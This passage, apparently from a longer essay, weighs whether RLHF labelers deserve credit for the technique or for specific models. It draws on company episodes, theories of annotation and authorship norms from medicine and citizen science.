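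Both books argue persuasively that companies depended on the work and organized it to keep costs low. They are weaker evidence of how a particular technique developed. The annotator in *Feeding the Machine* reviews footage of drivers in Uganda, which has little to do with ranking a chatbot's answers. Hao covers OpenAI much more closely, but the Nairobi workers in her account labeled text for a filter. The technical papers better explain why OpenAI moved from continuous labeling to batches in 2020 and how Anthropic chose its crowdworkers.

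The metaphors of AI as an empire or an extraction machine also present a labeler mainly as someone from whom a company takes something. That fits many of the cases, but it can obscure the knowledge that workers brought to the job. For example, a Sama worker asked how to classify an ambiguous story, and contractors rewarded progress in Enduro in a way nobody had requested.

### From one person to one model

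Most of the testimony comes from people who chose to speak, and reporters and campaigners have good reasons to look for the worst cases. Disturbing material, unpaid work and sudden dismissals deserve attention, but labelers whose work was uneventful are much less likely to appear in a documentary. Company surveys, such as the one OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers, can make the work look better than it was. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't correct these biases, because they come from different workers and jobs, and neither group represents labelers as a whole.

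The publications also outnumber the witnesses. Okinyi, Mathenge, Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, all contributed to the Data Workers' Inquiry, and journalists have interviewed several of them repeatedly. Each account may add something, but five articles that quote Okinyi are not five independent confirmations of what happened at Sama. Payslips and internal messages, like those Perrigo saw for TIME, are especially valuable because they can confirm a person's memory without relying on that person again.

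None of these sources links one person's labels to a model's behavior. To do that, a researcher would need every comparison, each with an ID for the labeler who made it, and would have to retrain the model without that person's comparisons. Developers have come close only with groups, as when OpenAI left out some of the labelers in experiments in 2020 and 2022. Anthropic's red-teaming dataset identifies workers by number, but the company has published no experiment that removes them one at a time.

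Even with complete records, such an experiment might detect no effect. A labeler who made 2,000 of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons supplied about 0.14 percent of them, and removing those could easily change the model less than random variation between training runs does. The effect of an instruction given to every labeler at once would be easier to study. Google could compare ratings of specialized answers from before and after it changed its instructions in late 2024, then train a reward model on each set and see where their scores differ.

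## Does labeling count as building the technique?

A single labeler may have no measurable effect on a model that depends on the whole group's work. It is hard to discuss what that labeler is owed because writers often merge the claims that labelers affected the result, that they deserve credit for it, and that they deserved better pay.

Each claim can be true without the others. The software engineers on Project Marlin are well paid but anonymous. Sama's workers have a strong case for better pay, although they contributed almost nothing to RLHF. OpenAI's 2019 labelers clearly affected the model by favoring copied summaries, but the researchers considered many of those choices mistakes, which don't usually earn people credit.

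RLHF is a general method, and InstructGPT is one model that OpenAI made with it. Labelers could have a good claim to credit for a model but a weak one for the method, just as a mason can help build a bridge without having invented the arch.

### The case for crediting the designers alone

The method is an idea that doesn't depend on any particular workforce. In 2017 the researchers did some of the labeling themselves, so the method worked without contractors. In 2022 Anthropic had a model guided by written principles make the harmlessness comparisons, and kept the rest of the procedure.

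Labelers also followed instructions. OpenAI hired people who tended to agree with its researchers and told them to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. If labelers mainly reproduced the researchers' standards, the researchers seem to deserve the credit for the result.

Finally, other people could have done the job. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data almost as well as the choices of labelers in it, which suggests that forty different contractors would have produced a similar model.

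This last argument would also deny credit to the designers. Two teams introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011, so the idea would probably have appeared without either one, but nobody thinks this means the teams deserve no credit. A defender of the designers can answer that very few researchers could have taken their place, whereas thousands of people could have ranked chatbot answers. That is a good reason to give each designer more credit than each labeler, but not to give the labelers none.

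### Replaceable by design

*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) gives another reason to be wary of the argument from replaceability. Irani studied Mechanical Turk for four years and helped run a tool for its workers during that time. Clients post tasks there through a web page or a few lines of code. Each result comes with the time the task took and a string of letters and numbers in place of the worker's name. Clients can refuse to pay without explaining why. One large client told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the work itself.

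An Amazon executive told Irani that showing so little about workers saved clients time and protected workers from discrimination by race or gender. Irani argues that it also lets programmers think of themselves as innovators when they are managing a large, low-paid workforce. Companies have a financial motive to encourage this view. At one industry panel, an investor said that software companies receive higher valuations and admitted having hoped that a crowdsourcing firm was "a technology company and not a labor company".

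If Irani is right, platforms and their clients partly create the replaceability that others treat as inherent in the work. OpenAI's automated exchange with its vendor in 2019 closely fits her description. But OpenAI's researchers later trained labelers and talked to them directly, and Anthropic stayed in regular contact with the workers it selected on Mechanical Turk. Companies that test, train and keep particular people evidently don't regard all workers as interchangeable.

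But Irani's argument is limited, because an interface that hides differences between workers would look the same if there were few differences to hide. Evidence from InstructGPT suggests that people from the same vendors ranked answers fairly similarly.

### What the labelers supplied

The broadest argument for the labelers is that the designers' mathematics, which determines how a model learns from choices, can't determine what it learns without someone's judgments. If every labeler had made the opposite choice on every pair, the training algorithm would have run just as well, but the best-fitting reward model would have been −r instead of r.

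But the same could be said of any method that learns from data. Few people would say that the photographers whose pictures trained an image classifier helped invent image classification. Labelers have a claim to the method only if they supplied judgments and also affected how researchers collect or use them.

Labelers influenced the method in a few cases. Early labelers' questions helped shape OpenAI's 2020 guide for rating summaries. The mixed results of 2019 were also one reason for the closer supervision that followed. In this second case, the labelers' choices exposed a flaw in the procedure, but their influence was weaker because the researchers diagnosed the problem and designed the remedy.

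Labelers have a better claim to having helped build particular models than to having built the technique. InstructGPT's labelers wrote requests that customers weren't yet sending, and Anthropic's workers decided for themselves how to provoke its models, so both groups did more than apply a standard to material that researchers had prepared. In the game Enduro, the contractors' own way of judging helped the agent. That contribution is different in kind from a prompt, which has an identifiable writer, because the contractors shared a habit of judging that they may not have noticed.

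### Extension, evidence and authority

Much of this dispute depends on what a labeler is supposed to do. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers have treated labels in three different ways, usually without saying which.

When labels are an *extension* of the designers' judgment, labelers should answer as the designers would if they had time. Designers can overrule any label they disagree with, because their own view is the standard. When labels are *evidence*, labelers tell designers something they don't know, such as whether a medical dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. Designers who ignore such a label may be missing a good reason to change their minds. When labelers have *authority*, their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it mistaken.

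A developer that wants labelers to extend its own judgment should hire people who agree with it, and can treat disagreement among them as noise. If it instead wants to know what the public thinks, it should hire a representative group and record their disagreements, which are part of what it is trying to measure.

Coyne discusses who is responsible for a model's behavior but not who deserves credit for it. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from the three models.

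| A label is | Suitable labelers | What disagreement means | Credit that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Usually an error | For skilled work to someone else's standard |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually an error by someone | For knowledge the designers lacked |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | A real difference of opinion | For informing the designers, often as a group |
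| An exercise of authority | A representative group, chosen at random | A real difference of opinion | For the decision itself, along with responsibility for it |

Under the extension model, labelers can deserve credit for their skill even if developers keep all the responsibility, as Coyne writes they do. It takes skill to apply another person's standard to thousands of unfamiliar cases, and OpenAI turned away candidates who couldn't do it well enough. Labelers would get no credit for this skill if credit always went with responsibility, but they can be credited for it without being credited for the standard.

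Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers as extension, and quotes the InstructGPT researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". That statement favors crediting the designers, although the same researchers also named their labelers as a source of the preferences the model learned. Coyne also finds it inconsistent that OpenAI asked prospective labelers which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, since the question makes sense only if labelers know things the researchers don't.

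Anthropic's first RLHF paper of 2022 is Coyne's main evidence, because the researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and didn't select them for agreement. That would give the workers a stronger claim to having helped build the technique than OpenAI's labelers have. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the Slack channel exposed workers to the researchers' opinions, as Coyne acknowledges, and the page of worked examples would have done the same. Coyne is wrong to describe Constitutional AI as having no annotators, since crowdworkers still made all the comparisons for helpfulness.

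Labelers did not have authority in any of the episodes. Coyne argues that they have it only if they represent the wider population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI's forty contractors and Anthropic's thirty or so regulars weren't representative, and both companies could discard any label. It is therefore misleading to say that labelers "decided" ChatGPT's values, since they had some discretion but no right to make the final decision.

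Coyne also warns that a developer might advertise labelers' independence while keeping control, making the labelers seem partly to blame for a harmful model. Credit can be misplaced in the same way. Anyone who blames labelers for a model's faults, as Anthropic's researchers at first did for evasiveness, accepts that the labelers' judgments shaped the model, and should accept that they shaped its strengths too.

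### Labels that aren't preferences

All of this assumes that a label expresses a judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels may not. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on subjects they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

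They looked for the same behavior in two public datasets in which people rated prompts or answers from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, a person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards. When two prompts had the same meaning, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time and by 15 points or less about 71 percent of the time.

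Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer very differently on different occasions. They judged that in 25 of these, or 57 percent, the person had no real preference. That percentage can't be applied to labels in general, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistent ratings.

The findings also may not fully apply to the comparisons usually used in RLHF. Suppose a labeler scores two answers 80 and 60 one day, and 50 and 30 the next. Each score drops by 30 points, but the labeler prefers the same answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Nobody can run their test on most RLHF datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same answers twice.

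If some labels are close to arbitrary, labelers have a weaker claim to have put their values into a model, but they don't necessarily have less influence on it. Arbitrary choices have little effect if they cancel out, but Ghafouri and colleagues found a pattern in the inconsistency. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this gap might come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern is real, labelers can change a model considerably through answers that are weak evidence of what they value. The objection that labels are arbitrary applies less to prompts and demonstrations, because a usable answer to a difficult request is valuable whether or not its writer has settled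 preferences.

The study strengthens the case for investigating how labelers work. Demographic, political, psychological and behavioral measures explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers can't fix it by hiring a different kind of person. The remaining possible causes are the wording of the task, the material and the conditions of work. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they didn't compare labelers with different deadlines or rates of pay. Coyne, who approaches the subject from philosophy, also recommends interviewing labelers about what the work is like.

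### Authorship in medicine

Other sciences have had to decide how to credit people who supply data. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four conditions for authorship, all of which an author must meet:

- a substantial contribution to designing the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
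- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for the work

These rules don't bind machine-learning conferences, but they are a useful test. Whether labelers meet the first condition depends on their role. A labeler who reports a personal preference is more like a survey respondent, who supplies data without becoming a researcher. One who applies the researchers' standard is more like a technician who grades tissue samples for a research team, and so helps acquire the data. Labelers of the second kind may therefore meet the condition more easily, even though they have less claim to be the source of the model's values.

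Most labelers would fail the other three conditions, but the ICMJE says researchers shouldn't use these to exclude someone who meets the first, and should offer that person the chance to review and approve the paper. A labeler working under a code name can't review a paper about a model they have never heard of, so secrecy can rule out authorship however good the work was.

People who don't qualify as authors should still appear in the acknowledgments, individually or as a group, with a description of what they did. The ICMJE advises getting their written permission first, because being named may suggest that they endorse the findings. By this standard, InstructGPT's list of names was generous. Anthropic's two papers on human feedback fell short, since they could have thanked the crowdworkers as a group without identifying anyone.

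NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* offer a finer way to describe contributions, with 14 roles ranging from "conceptualization" to "funding acquisition". Labeling has no role of its own, but it fits partly under "investigation", which includes collecting data, and partly under "data curation", which includes annotating it. NISO states that the roles don't determine who is an author and that people can use them outside articles, so a developer could apply them to labelers without changing its rules on authorship. Some machine-learning researchers already use the system for themselves. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the roles that each of its 11 authors performed.

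### Fifty-seven thousand players

Citizen science, in which volunteers contribute to research, is a closer precedent. In the online game Foldit, players reshape a protein on screen to find its natural structure, and earn points for lowering its calculated energy. *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) tested players on ten proteins whose structures weren't yet public. The players beat a standard program on five and did about as well on three. The program came closer on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong.

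Cooper and colleagues list "Foldit players" as the last author of their paper, although the division of labor resembles RLHF's. In their statement of contributions, they write that more than 57,000 players generated the data through their feedback and play, while the named authors did the development and analysis.

The players had also done more than supply data. They invented strategies, such as pulling a structure apart and accepting a worse score for a while to reach a better one, and the developers turned successful players' approaches into tools for everyone. RLHF's nearest equivalent is the 2020 guide that included labelers' questions. Most labelers had no comparable chance to change the procedure, so they made no similar contributions partly because of how developers organized the work.

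Later Foldit researchers have credited players differently. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) lists four scientists in the byline and the players in a supplement. But when a public databank uses a player's structure, the structure's page gives the player's game name if the player agrees. This credit is less prestigious than authorship but much more informative. Developers could copy it more easily for demonstrations, which each have one writer, than for comparisons, which a reward model blends together.

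Sandin, Baard and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship and Citizen Science*, call such credit exceptional even for volunteers. They argue for more of it for fairness and transparency, since a paper that omits volunteers overstates the professionals' share. They also consider listing the group as an author when thousands of small contributions matter only in combination, but it is unclear how a group would take responsibility. If some of 2,000 birdwatchers invented their sightings, for example, it would be odd to hold all of them accountable.

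This problem is smaller when a few people do most of the work. In a Danish project to tag historical photographs, seven of 2,433 volunteers did about 94 percent of the tagging. Sandin and colleagues think such people should get the chance to qualify as authors. The work on Anthropic's early data was nearly as concentrated, so by the same reasoning the company could have offered its most active workers that chance.

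Paying labelers doesn't settle whether they deserve credit. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are also paid, and nobody regards their salaries as a substitute for authorship. Payment matters more to the argument from gratitude, since volunteers get nothing but credit for their effort. But gratitude is only one of the reasons for giving credit that Resnik (2019) lists in *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, alongside fairness, accountability and trust.

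### Proposals within machine learning

Researchers who build language datasets have made similar proposals. *Building Better* (2024), a paper on languages with little available data, recommends crediting people who help curate data or design the annotation process as authors, and telling annotators that they are welcome to take on a larger role and could become co-authors. This would give annotators the opportunity that the ICMJE asks for, without treating every label as a reason for authorship. The proposal suits small projects better than a vendor's workforce of thousands, because on a small project the annotators may be the only team members who speak the language.

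A more modest reform would be to describe the work properly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, finds that researchers often don't report how they checked quality, or the annotators' pay, demographics and training. It does not take a lack of reported training to mean that annotators received none. Better reporting would supply much of the evidence that both sides of the argument lack, though it wouldn't settle who deserves credit.

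### The two cases against the four episodes

| Episode | For crediting the designers alone | For including the labelers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Researchers could do the labeling themselves, and they diagnosed the problems of 2019 | Contractors' own way of judging helped in Enduro; early labelers' questions went into the 2020 guide |
| InstructGPT | Researchers chose and instructed the labelers; new labelers judged much as the old ones did | Labelers wrote most of the prompts for demonstrations, and most of the demonstrations |
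| Sama in Nairobi | The labels trained a classifier and not a reward model | Workers supplied judgments for a different safeguard and raised at least one hard question about its categories |
| Anthropic, 2022 | A model later replaced workers' comparisons for harmlessness | Workers chose what to ask, and the replacement still used their provocations |

In the three episodes that involve RLHF, labelers affected the models, while researchers devised the training procedure and usually made the final decisions. The arguments on both sides are compatible with these facts, but they differ on whether work done under someone else's direction can be a contribution to knowledge. The rules of other sciences suggest that it can, though often one that merits an acknowledgment instead of authorship.

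The labelers' claim is strongest for InstructGPT, where they created material as well as judging it. The comparison with the FLAN and T0 models suggests that this material made a difference. Their claim to the general method rests mostly on the 2020 project. It is harder to argue that the 2017 contractors contributed something the designers couldn't have, because researchers did the same job on other tasks.

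The Nairobi case is relevant here mainly because it shows that pay and credit are separate questions. The workers' claim to better pay rests on their wages, the material they had to read and the harm it did them, so it would be just as strong if OpenAI had never used their labels. *Building Better* likewise treats fair pay as something owed to every annotator and discusses co-authorship separately. In ordinary RLHF contracts, too, a labeler whose comparisons were all discarded has little claim to credit for the model, but has the same claim to pay as anyone else who worked the same hours.
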